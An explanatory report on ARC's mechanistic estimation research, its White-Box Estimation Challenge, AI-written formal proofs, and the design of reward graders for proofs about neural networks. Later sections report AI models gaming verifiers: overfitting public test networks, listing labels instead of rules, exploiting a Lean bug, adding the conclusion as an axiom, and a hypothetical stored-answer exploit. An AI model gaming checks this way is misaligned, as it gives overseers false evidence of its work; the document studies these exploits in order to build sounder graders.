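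In a small example, two hidden neurons compute max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs. A neuron in the next layer computes max(0, d), where d is the difference between the two hidden neurons' outputs.

- Each hidden neuron has a variance of 0.341, so d has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682.
- If d had a normal distribution, the last neuron's average would be √0.682 × 0.399 = 0.329.
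- A correction for the fourth cumulant, which reflects how heavy the tails are, lowers this to 0.313.
- The true average is 0.282.

Sampling would need about 120 runs to match the first estimate and 280 to match the second. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up many small terms, so its input is much closer to normally distributed and the estimate is much more accurate. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that the method beats sampling for wide enough networks, and experiments showed the same. But each layer passes its errors on to the next, and the advantage disappears as networks get deeper. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents competitive methods for other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logic formulas.

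To find better methods, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants submit a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer for normally distributed inputs. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

(mean squared error) × max(floor, computation used / computation allowed)

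The floor keeps inaccurate programs that use very little compute from winning. The challenge page lists the floor as 0.5, but the published Phase 1 scores fit a floor of about 0.1.

| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

The figures for the first two rounds come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, although the challenge page gives half as much for the warm-up. In each round, the budget in the table is enough for about 65,000 runs of the network. The prizes total more than $150,000.

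Contestants could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. In Phase 1, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published methods and their scores on the public leaderboard.

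| Phase 1 entry | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Leading entry, method unpublished | 0.18 |
| Evenly spread inputs with a mechanistic correction (Team Puffi) | 0.91 |
| Evenly spread inputs (skye_nygaard) | 1.55 |
| Ordinary random sampling, for comparison | 6.47 |
| Mechanistic estimate (Team Puffi) | 16.5 |

Random inputs leave gaps in some directions and bunch together in others. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) avoids this by using the same fixed set of inputs for every network. The complete set has 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions, plus their opposites, for a total of 66,048 inputs. Any two directions from different groups meet at the same angle, apart from sign. The method extrapolates from tested inputs to untested ones, so it isn't mechanistic.

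Another contestant, kaileh57, proved that for an idealized network of infinite width, no fixed set of that many inputs with nonnegative weights can improve on the complete set by more than about 0.023%. A program checked the numerical part of the proof with interval arithmetic. The leading entry's error is about a fifth of this method's, so jamesrahenry infers that the entry adapts to each network in some unpublished way.

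Mechanistic calculation did help as a supplement to sampling. Team Puffi followed cumulants through the first nine layers and used the result to correct the sampled average, which reduced the error by 17.6%. The team's purely mechanistic entry improved on ARC's method, with 77% less error than one version of it at 32 layers, but it still scored worse than random sampling.

Depth explains much of this. In a separate comparison at small, equal budgets, jamesrahenry found that sampling overtook a simple mechanistic method at about 32 layers for networks of width 256, but only at 48 or more for width 1,024. For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower to give mechanistic methods a better chance. A win for such a method would be weaker evidence for ARC's approach than a win at the original size, because ARC had already shown that its methods do well on wide networks.

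The public scores are provisional because AIcrowd ranks the final entries on new networks that no contestant has seen. AIcrowd also removed two entries with impossibly good scores from the Phase 1 leaderboard. The program that counts operations missed about half of them in some matrix products, and one contestant disclosed an entry that had benefited from this flaw. Phase 2 closed on October 17, 2026, and a contestant said the winners would be announced on November 15. By early December, neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published final rankings for either phase.

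Contestants can also get a low score without sharing what they learned. The first version of the census cites a contestant who looked through 1,405 submissions and found 864 that scored better than his own, nearly all without a published method.

The grade is also limited by how the organizers obtain the right answers. They ran each network roughly a billion times, about 15,000 times as often as a contestant's budget would allow. That is accurate enough for an ordinary average. But a billion runs would almost certainly miss a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so the program would have no reference to compare an estimate with. People would therefore have to trust methods graded on common events to estimate the rare ones that motivated the research.

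### The search for a formal test

The contest's score can't distinguish a mechanistic method from a clever sampler, and no other program can while "mechanistic" is defined only informally. ARC spent about six months looking for a formal substitute. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on December 4, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that the strongest version of this idea had failed.

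They had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a small margin. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error proportional to 1/N. Summed over larger and larger budgets, these errors grow without limit, like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, so an estimator whose errors have a finite sum must improve slightly faster than sampling. If the conjecture had been true, AI systems might have found mechanistic estimators just by searching for estimators with this purely mathematical property.

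The researchers found estimators with this property for several problems, including random logic formulas. Then an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim, and ARC confirmed it in Lean. The counterexample disproves a version that counts how often an estimator accesses random data, and Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture, about computing time, very likely false too. The substitute also had a separate weakness, because methods that use evenly spread inputs often have a finite sum too but aren't mechanistic.

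Hilton and colleagues still find the property useful as a rough target for AI systems. They think the counterexample is little evidence against the matching sampling principle, which only requires doing as well as sampling. But they call the person-year of work a strategic mistake, even given what they knew beforehand, because AI systems were likely to be able to solve such a formal problem soon. ARC has since moved effort toward conceptual work, such as deciding which problems to pose.

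### Christiano's case for the agenda, and the doubts

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in August 2026. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising backup. Ordinary training can only reward what a model does on the inputs it receives, so a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere still earns full reward. A mechanistic estimate could predict behavior in situations that developers can't set up, and developers could train against that prediction.

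Christiano thinks the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he believes is very likely. He argues that people have eventually explained nearly every surprising regularity they found in mathematics and physics. The second is that explaining what a network does isn't much harder than training it, which he considers less likely than not. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically for models trained on real data and answering questions that sampling can't. If the bets are wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

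Winer, of ARC, writes that its researchers don't fully understand a single nontrivial case of turning a trained model's structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag. He also notes that most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled in the same way, no analysis of the finished network would succeed, so ARC wants to follow the whole training process.

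Some commenters on Christiano's post doubted that a complete explanation would settle what matters. One argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and their situation, so one can't tell from the weights which differences in behavior are harmful. Another asked what would ensure that a property keeps its intended meaning once it becomes part of a training objective. Christiano answered that ARC currently works on quantities with exact definitions, and that he has only a partial answer for properties without a good definition. Asked about a chess program that sometimes plays badly on purpose, he said an estimator would give a lower probability of winning in those games but would never report that the program isn't trying. For catastrophes, one would likewise have to ask for the probability that an investigation would find something terribly wrong, and one would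 need a better question if the model could deceive the investigators.

Another commenter objected that the research could also speed up AI development. A compressed explanation of how a network performs a task might help someone build a network that does the same thing but uses less compute.

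## What AI systems have proved so far, about software and about networks

An AI research assistant would have to write proofs to do these tasks, and AI systems can now write proofs far too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Claude also put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

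Software is a closer comparison to neural networks than mathematics is, because mathematicians can choose objects that are pleasant to reason about, while anyone verifying a program or a network has to take it as it is.

### No-crash proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic ran the project with Theorem, a software verification company. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. This method, called fuzzing, still leaves most inputs untried.

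Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, where a test program passes data to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for every input under 64 megabytes. The theorems concern compiled code for RISC-V, a type of processor, so they hold even if the compiler has bugs. Their assumptions include the accuracy of a mathematical model of the processor and of the Linux operating system.

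Claude turned fuzz tests that people had already written into exact formal statements, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина. A fuzz test is a short program that feeds an input to a library. Each test had run on only a sample of inputs, but the theorem based on it covers all inputs up to the limit. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them line by line. People still have to judge whether the statements and the model of the machine are right.

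When Claude found a bug, it patched the code and proved the new version instead. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, conditions a fuzzer would be unlikely to try.

The usual comparison is with seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof has 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point. But the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger guarantee than not crashing. A decompression library that turned every file into zeros could satisfy Claude's theorems. The project is good evidence that AI has made modest guarantees,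 such as not crashing, easy to prove, and weaker evidence about full correctness.

Y Combinator's *Jobs at Theorem* lists Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross as Theorem's founders. Both worked on the first compact proofs, on Max-of-K, and both co-wrote Anthropic's post. Gross worked on software proofs before he turned to networks. During his PhD, according to Filan, he was on the team that verified encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol behind secure websites.

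### Deciding what to prove

Google DeepMind's AI agents proved a stronger kind of property for the Signal Protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. They proved that the core cryptographic code, as compiled, protects messages sent before and after someone temporarily compromises a device. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Human experts helped write the specifications and reviewed every one. The researchers also put back two bugs that Signal had already fixed, and the system proved both buggy versions insecure.

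The team spent most of its effort on specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the researchers' conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar experience, in which the company's staff spent most of their time rewriting Claude's definitions until a human auditor could read them.

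Proofs about software have quickly become cheap to produce. In a test that Ehrenborg describes in *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*, the small model GPT-5-mini reproduced only 17 of 65 Lean proofs about a cryptography library. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents produced about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, at an average cost of a few dollars per line of code.

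### Invariants in code and in weights

Proving something about a program usually requires an invariant, a rule that stays true as the program runs. For example, a counter might never exceed the length of the list it points into. Barrier functions, like the one for the vehicle in the wind, also express invariants.

Anthropic has measured how much it helps a model to be told the invariant, the rule that the software is supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, each of which broke an invariant. Claude Mythos 5 looked for the bugs by trying to argue, in ordinary prose, that the code was correct. It found all 21 when researchers supplied the broken invariant, but only 8 when it had to infer the invariant from the code. When it instead reviewed the code as an agent, it found 20 with the invariant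 supplied and 11 without.

Newer models are better at inferring the rule. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs by code review without help. Some of this may be memorization, since recent models could describe most of the bugs disclosed before 2025 without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five.

Even in the harder version of this test, the code contained hints about what its developers intended. Programmers choose names, write comments and split a program into parts with separate jobs. Nobody designed the weights of a trained network, and they come with no documentation. If researchers chose the training task, as with Max-of-K, they know the right answers but still have to discover how the network finds them. In the modular-addition networks, earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm but missed that each neuron's output phase is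 almost exactly twice its input phase. Gross told Filan that finding a reasonably short proof is "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network. For a language model, people often also lack a specification of what counts as a right answer.

The regularities in a network are also only approximate. When Claude found that a library broke its rule, it could fix the library. But when one phase in a network is slightly more than twice another, the proof has to bound the effect of that deviation, because it isn't a bug. One can instead change the network until it fits the rule, as Somani did with GPT-2, but then the theorem is about a different model.

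Long proofs are also less useful for networks than for software. A 750,000-line proof that a program never crashes is still useful, because it covers more inputs than anyone could test. A compact proof about a small network is useful only if checking it takes less computation than running the network on every input.

### AI-written proofs about networks

There is little direct evidence that AI systems can prove things about trained networks. No published benchmark seems to test language models on compact proofs, certified circuits or error bounds for sparse autoencoders, and no AI system appears to have independently found a compact proof for a trained network.

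The clearest success is in writing the rules that network verifiers use. For each kind of operation, a verifier needs a rule that turns bounds on the input into bounds on the output. Experts usually write these rules by hand, but Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had language models write them.

One example is HardSigmoid, an activation function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and rises in a straight line between them. The model has to propose a rule that gives two lines for any input range the verifier supplies, one that never goes above the function and one that never goes below it. Suppose its rule for the upper line is to connect the function's values at the two ends of the range. For inputs from 0 to 6, that line is 0.5 + x/12. At x = 3 the line gives 0.75 but the function is 1, so the rule's upper bound is too low by 0.25.

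A program first checks each proposal for errors of form and has a second model repair them. A solver then tries to prove the rule for every possible range. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program computes a score for how badly the rule fails, and the first model receives the counterexample and the score for its next attempt. The score is zero when the rule is correct.

No correct rule of this type for HardSigmoid existed in the literature, so the model couldn't have memorized one. Gu and colleagues report that their system matched handwritten rules for common functions and found precise new rules for more complicated ones. The weak point in the Max-of-K proofs is that a person has to check every new general argument. Here the solver checked the general argument as well. But the rules describe single operations that people had defined exactly, so the models didn't have to discover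 anything about a trained network.

AI has also helped to build verification tools. Vibecheck, which is largely AI-written, finished nine places ahead of nnenum, an older tool from the same university, among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. However, nnenum ran without a graphics processor. Ladner and Althoff used AI to write Lean proofs about additions to their verifier. An OpenAI model disproved one of ARC's conjectures about estimators. Hayes and colleagues had a model write programs that imitate attention heads, but they only measured how well the programs fit and did not prove anything about them.

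Other projects come close to the task. *BarrierBench* (2025) evaluates language models on safety verification for systems that change over time, and in *LLM2Cert* (2026) language models write certificates for a solver or Lean to check. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies whether a model can tell what a network does from a text listing of its weights, without running it. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats the study with Claude. In some of its experiments, Claude is allowed to test its changes to the weights on 5 to 50 batches of data, but not to run an automatic search. An AI research assistant would need to be able to read weights to find invariants in them, though reading weights correctly doesn't prove anything about them.

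Manifund's *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp* describes a small project, planned for August to November 2026, in which AI agents prove theorems about transformers in Lean. Its first question is how many attention heads a transformer needs to represent a given function of yes-or-no inputs. Answers would describe what transformers can compute, not what a particular transformer has learned. The applicants think the most likely cause of failure is that the agents will need so much expert steering that they save no work.

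Proofs about very large networks are possible when they concern a single run. FlashProve, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, and checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. Each proof covers only one reply, not how the model would respond to other requests.

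### What language models did in ARC's contest

The White-Box Estimation Challenge provides more evidence. The Alignment Research Center encouraged contestants to use language models as much as they liked, and wanted to learn how far models could get on a problem with a clear score.

According to jamesrahenry, nearly every report from the last weeks of Phase 1 describes AI agents running most of the experiments while a person directed and audited them. One contestant, who wrote an 82-page report, never opened a code editor during the contest and wondered whether "orchestrator" or "curious sidekick" was the better name for the human role.

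Another contestant left almost all of the research to language models, including the ideas. GPT-5.5 began with ARC's published method and improved it in a loop. When the score jumped, the contestant asked a different model to check the work. That model found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test networks. Later, Claude Fable started generating its own test cases, and the contestant barred it from using them for evaluation. The final entry clearly beat ordinary random sampling but was well behind the leader.

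The models also left a list of 69 ideas that hadn't worked, with measurements for each. Few contestants would have had the patience to produce such a list by hand. But three of the programs that summarized the experiments used an incorrect formula, which reversed the conclusion about at least one idea. The raw data were correct, so the mistake could be found and fixed afterward.

It is harder to say whether anyone understood more by the end of the contest. Two teams found by trial and error that multiplying a mechanistic estimate by about 0.992 improves it threefold, and jamesrahenry reports that nobody can derive that number. The Alignment Research Center had said beforehand that it wasn't sure it could draw general insights from strong entries written mainly by language models, so it offered a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea explained in a technical report.

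### ARC's plan to automate its own work

ARC's researchers already use AI heavily. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano advertised for an "automation lead" to build better tools, make the organization's use of AI more systematic, and get access to models and computing power. ARC aims to automate itself as quickly as possible.

Christiano doesn't expect this to cover everything soon. He thinks AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good only in the short term, even while AI speeds up other work. People may also be unable to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to rely on them. He gives this as a reason to develop ARC's approach now, so that an ambitious plan already exists in a form AI systems can work on.

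## How such a task would be graded, and how the grade could be earned without insight

Training an AI research assistant on proofs about neural networks would require many problems and a program that scores every answer. The table presents the main cases as training tasks of this kind.

| Task | Given | Submitted | Check | Score | Ways to make it harder | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
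| Accuracy proof for a small transformer | trained network and its task | program that computes a bound, proof that the program is sound | proof assistant, then a run of the program | certified accuracy, operations used | longer inputs, more layers, ReLU neurons | proof checker, encoding of the network |
| Explanation of a group-arithmetic network | trained network, fixed bounding program | a label for each neuron | run of the program | certified accuracy, running time | larger groups | argument that the program is sound |
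| Certified circuit | network, example inputs, radius, tolerance | list of components to keep | network verifier | components removed | larger radius, smaller tolerance | verifier |
| Language model rebuilt for a solver | model, prompts, reference program | attention program, retrained weights, circuit | solver | edges in the circuit, rise in loss | more prompts, less regular tasks | solver, encoding of the circuit |
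| Copy of a language model's layer | layer, box of input vectors | retrained autoencoder or transcoder | network verifier | largest possible error, features active at once | larger box, later layers | verifier, assumption that the box covers real text |
| Safe controller | model of the physical system, limits to respect | controller and barrier function | network verifier | size of the region proved safe | more state variables, stronger disturbances | verifier, model of the system |
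| Estimate of average behavior | network | estimating program | comparison with a very long sampling run | squared error, operations used | deeper networks, trained networks | sampled reference, operation counter |

For most of these tasks, the submission is only data or weights, which existing programs can grade. But a fixed grading program can only confirm the kinds of explanation its designers foresaw. The accuracy proofs can use new kinds of argument, as long as each comes with a soundness proof.

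### A training task built on Max-of-K

The Max-of-K networks are a good starting point because Gross and colleagues have measured 102 proof strategies on them. To build the task, a program would first train thousands of small transformers with different random starting points and input lengths. The assistant could study some of these networks, and the rest would stay hidden for grading.

People would write the theorem once, in Lean, and it would never change:

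for all weights W and all certificates π, C(W, π) ≤ accuracy(W)

Here accuracy(W) is the share of possible inputs for which the transformer with weights W returns the largest number. The assistant submits the program C and a Lean proof of the theorem for that C. It also submits a search program that examines a network and produces π, for example a table of gaps. The search program needs no checking, because the theorem holds for every π. Gross told Filan that a proof assistant could replace his team's pen-and-paper soundness arguments.

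The grader compiles the proof against its own copy of the theorem and lists the axioms the proof uses. It then runs the search program and C on the hidden networks and counts C's operations. C must use exact fractions, or ranges that always round outward, so that rounding can't push the bound above the true accuracy.

Early in training, almost every Lean proof would fail, and a model learns nothing from a batch of attempts that all score zero. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, dealt with this problem for ordinary programs. A program verifier splits a claim into proof obligations, such as showing that a loop never reads past the end of a list. Their reward is

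s = Ω + 2·[fully verified] − 1·[specification changed] − 3·[something assumed instead of proved]

where Ω is the weighted share of obligations proved and each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The bonus of 2 goes only to proofs that pass an integrity check. The obligations are fixed in advance, so a model can't raise Ω by setting itself easier ones. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, and a complete one between 2 and 3. Changing the specification always scores 0 or less, and assuming the result scores −2 or less, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

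With this reward, the share of unseen problems for which a model wrote a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with only 71.0% after the same training with a pass-or-fail reward. When the model had to write only the proof for an existing program, the two rewards gave about the same results, 76.7% and 75.2%. For the Max-of-K theorem, the obligations could be the lemmas of a known proof. That would help a beginner, but it would also steer the assistant toward a strategy people have already found, so developers would have to drop the partial credit later.

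### Two reward formulas

Once a soundness proof passes, the reward has to combine the strength of the bound with the cost of computing it. Let T be tightness, the bound divided by the true accuracy. The grader knows the true accuracy because it can run each small network on every input in about a minute. Let S measure the saving in computation:

S = 1 − log₂(operations) / 47

Brute force takes 2⁴⁷ operations, so its S is 0, and each halving of the number of operations adds 1/47 to S. A simple reward would be either the average of T and S or their product.

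| Proof | T | S | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: accuracy is at least 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Brute force | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Brute force on half of the inputs | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Cubic | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Sub-cubic, no attention matrices multiplied out | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

Under the average, the trivial proof and brute force each get half marks, though neither requires any understanding. Both rank above the last proof, which uses a real discovery about how the network attends. Changing the weights doesn't fix this, because if tightness counts for a share w of the grade, brute force scores w and the trivial proof scores 1 − w, so one of them always gets at least half marks. A model whose first compact proofs certified little would learn to submit the trivial proof instead.

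Under the product, both score zero. Running the network on only some of the inputs scores at most 0.011, which happens at about 37% of the inputs. Even a perfect bound could score only about 0.72, because a program that reads each of the 8,320 weights once needs about 2¹³ operations.

The logarithm also matters, because if S were the fraction of operations saved, the cubic and sub-cubic proofs would both have an S above 0.999999, and there would be no reason to look for anything shorter than the cubic proof. With the logarithm, a proof that uses half as many operations as the cubic proof can be about four percentage points less tight and still earn the same grade.

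Mathematics doesn't determine that exchange rate, and the product still ranks the cubic proof above the sub-cubic one, even though the sub-cubic proof uses more of what the team learned about the network. *Evaluating Explanations* suggests a way around this. It judges an explanation by whether it extends the best available trade-offs between tightness and compactness. A grader could reward any proof that no earlier proof matches or beats on both measures. The cubic and sub-cubic proofs would then both earn a reward when first found, and copying either would earn nothing. However, the same proof would earn different rewards at different stages of training.

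### What a sound checker does not prevent

The product formula deals with vacuous accuracy bounds, but a theorem can also be empty because of its assumptions. If a precondition requires x to be at least 1 and at most 0, no input can meet it, so every network satisfies any postcondition. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic test for this, which replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still compiles. The project added the test after finding contradictory assumptions in a statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, which had passed an earlier faithfulness check that translated the formal statement back into ordinary language. The developers deliberately made their tests strict, so people have to spend time on false alarms. For a network, the grader can also require an input that satisfies the precondition.

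A theorem with consistent assumptions may still not state what people meant. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and about 400 of them came with a machine-checked certificate of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Some of the other warnings concern Lean's arithmetic conventions. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 if the numbers are natural numbers. A careless definition of a network's average loss would therefore give a perfect 0 on an empty set of inputs.

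The obvious remedy is to have people approve the statement before any proving starts. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes Trellis, a system that does this and reopens the review if a statement has to change. Ma and colleagues' grader extracts the specification from each submission and requires it to match the original exactly. But reading specifications takes time. In one of Ma and colleagues' two training sets, which is based on real software repairs, the median specification has 117 lines. A fixed statement also prevents the assistant from proposing a better one.

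If the assistant does write specifications, the grader needs a way to recognize weak ones. *SpecRL* (2026) first requires a specification to be true of the given program, then rewards it according to how many test cases it rejects. A grader for network specifications could include deliberately broken networks and reward specifications that rule them out, but this would catch only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

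The choice of domain can make a correct specification too easy to satisfy, as with the empty circuit and the barrier function that marks no states as safe. The grader can fix the domain or make the score depend on its size. This has no drawback for the Max-of-K networks, because their domain is every possible input. For a language model, a small domain may miss the inputs that matter, while a large one consists mostly of text nobody would write and makes the bound much weaker.

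An assistant could also prove its theorem about an altered model. To prevent this, the grader can keep its own copy of the weights and run C only on that copy. But many networks may then have no useful proof, since the results for both Somani's rebuilt language model and the retrained autoencoders depended on changing the network. If the rules allow changes, the score should fall as the new model's behavior differs more from the original's. Average loss is a poor measure of that difference because it can hide rare errors.

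Answers stored in C are harder to rule out. Suppose C contains the weights of one known network, and returns 0.9992 if the network it receives has exactly those weights and 0 otherwise. The theorem is then true for all weights, but the Lean proof has to establish the stored network's accuracy by brute force. Since the reward counts only C's operations, this submission would score about 0.72, the maximum. Running C on hidden networks would reduce the score to 0, and counting the time Lean needs to check the proof would also help. But a grader for a particular large language model has only that one network, so it can't test C on hidden ones.

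Language models already use a similar trick. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains instead, which satisfied a checker that only compared labels. One disguised its list as a rule about particular cars. The researchers then renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, because only a real rule still works after the names change.

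GPT-5 and other models trained with verifiable rewards produced such lists, but none of the tested models trained without those rewards did. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 of these shortcuts occurred in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. In a controlled experiment, training against the simple checker led to these shortcuts, but training against the renaming check did not. All of these results come from one kind of puzzle. A comparable test for a transformer without ReLU neurons would rotate its internal vectors and adjust the weights to match, which leaves its outputs unchanged. A bound based on a real explanation should still hold after this change, while a stored copy of the weights would no longer match the new ones.

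Errors in the encoding are the hardest to notice, because everything else can be correct. *SoundnessBench* (2024), the paper behind the verification competition's hidden counterexamples, reports bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. A theorem about a running network also has to specify the number format, since *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic can give different answers to the same sum. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing a grader on many generated answers before training begins, to find the wrong ones it accepts. During training, developers can mix in false theorems, since any accepted proof of one reveals a bug. This uses computation on problems that have no solution, and a model might learn to recognize the false theorems.

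### Evidence that models exploit formal graders

The clearest case is DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the model whose Lean proofs relied on a hidden placeholder. On a set of university competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem, Vamshi and Yang threw out 4 successes from ordinary sampling and 11 from a guided search. With 128 attempts, they threw out 8 and 19. They don't conclude that the search made the problem worse.

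Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced this kind of false success to a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0, which let a proof with a missing step pass without the usual warning. At least three proofs that the model's developers had reported depended on the bug, which the Lean developers have since fixed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

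Defective problems can make scores too high or too low. In an earlier version of one problem set, the assumptions of a theorem about repeating sequences contradicted each other, so a prover could solve it without doing any of the intended mathematics. Other statements were false, so no prover could solve them.

Models don't always cheat when they could. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate each problem into Lean and then prove or refute its conclusion, so they could have made the proofs easy by mistranslating. When they did both steps at once, they usually admitted failure instead of forcing a proof, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

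Splitting the work into two steps changed this. The models first wrote a translation, then received it back as fixed text and had to prove it. GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of the cases the researchers analyzed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the text from the two steps reveals these additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed text, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first step, and the language model that judged the translations didn't reliably detect the errors. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that a certain reading would make the theorem trivial, then chose that reading.

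Neither model was trained on these problems, so the experiment shows their default behavior, not what they would learn if false proofs earned rewards. For the Max-of-K task, the result is a good reason not to let the assistant control the theorem it has to prove.

Developers can't rely on the rewards to reveal such exploits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that average reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls, and that even a complete record of training may not reveal which accepted answers are wrong. The proposed correction uses reliable labels for a sample of answers. In the Max-of-K task, an independent brute-force run can supply these labels by showing whether a certified bound exceeds the true accuracy. For larger networks, sampling can expose only bounds that are clearly too high.

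### Whether a short proof measures understanding

If the checker, the theorem and the hidden networks all work as intended, a high score means that C computes a strong bound with little compute. Whether it also means that someone understands the network depends on what counts as a good explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* lists virtues of good explanations, drawn from the philosophy of science. The most important for choosing between explanations are that an explanation is simple, predicts things it wasn't built to fit, and would be worse if any part of it were changed.

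The full record of a network's calculations on every input is also an explanation. It is accurate, precise and testable, and it traces every cause. But it lacks the three most important virtues on the list, because it compresses nothing, predicts nothing new and barely changes in value if one alters a few small weights. The compact-proof reward penalizes it for its length, which is good evidence that the reward measures something close to simplicity.

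However, an explanation's simplicity can be measured by the number of things it mentions, the bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Evaluating Explanations* describes the right choice for neural networks as an open question. Compact proofs use a different measure, the computation needed to check the claim. Gross explained the difference to Filan using the example of a network that finds the maximum perfectly. The shortest description of its behavior is "it computes the maximum", but this leaves out how the network does so. A short proof has to connect the answer to the actual weights.

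Proof length also includes work that most people wouldn't call understanding. Gross compared such a proof to a complete explanation of how a person grows, which would have to describe growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison that would stop it. Most of the computation in the existing proofs goes into this second kind of work, so an assistant could raise its score with a sharper inequality and learn little about the algorithm. For example, the averaging trick doubled the certified accuracy of the sub-cubic proof but relied on only a small fact about the network. An assistant would earn nothing for discovering that attention scores rise almost linearly with token value, because no proof uses that fact.

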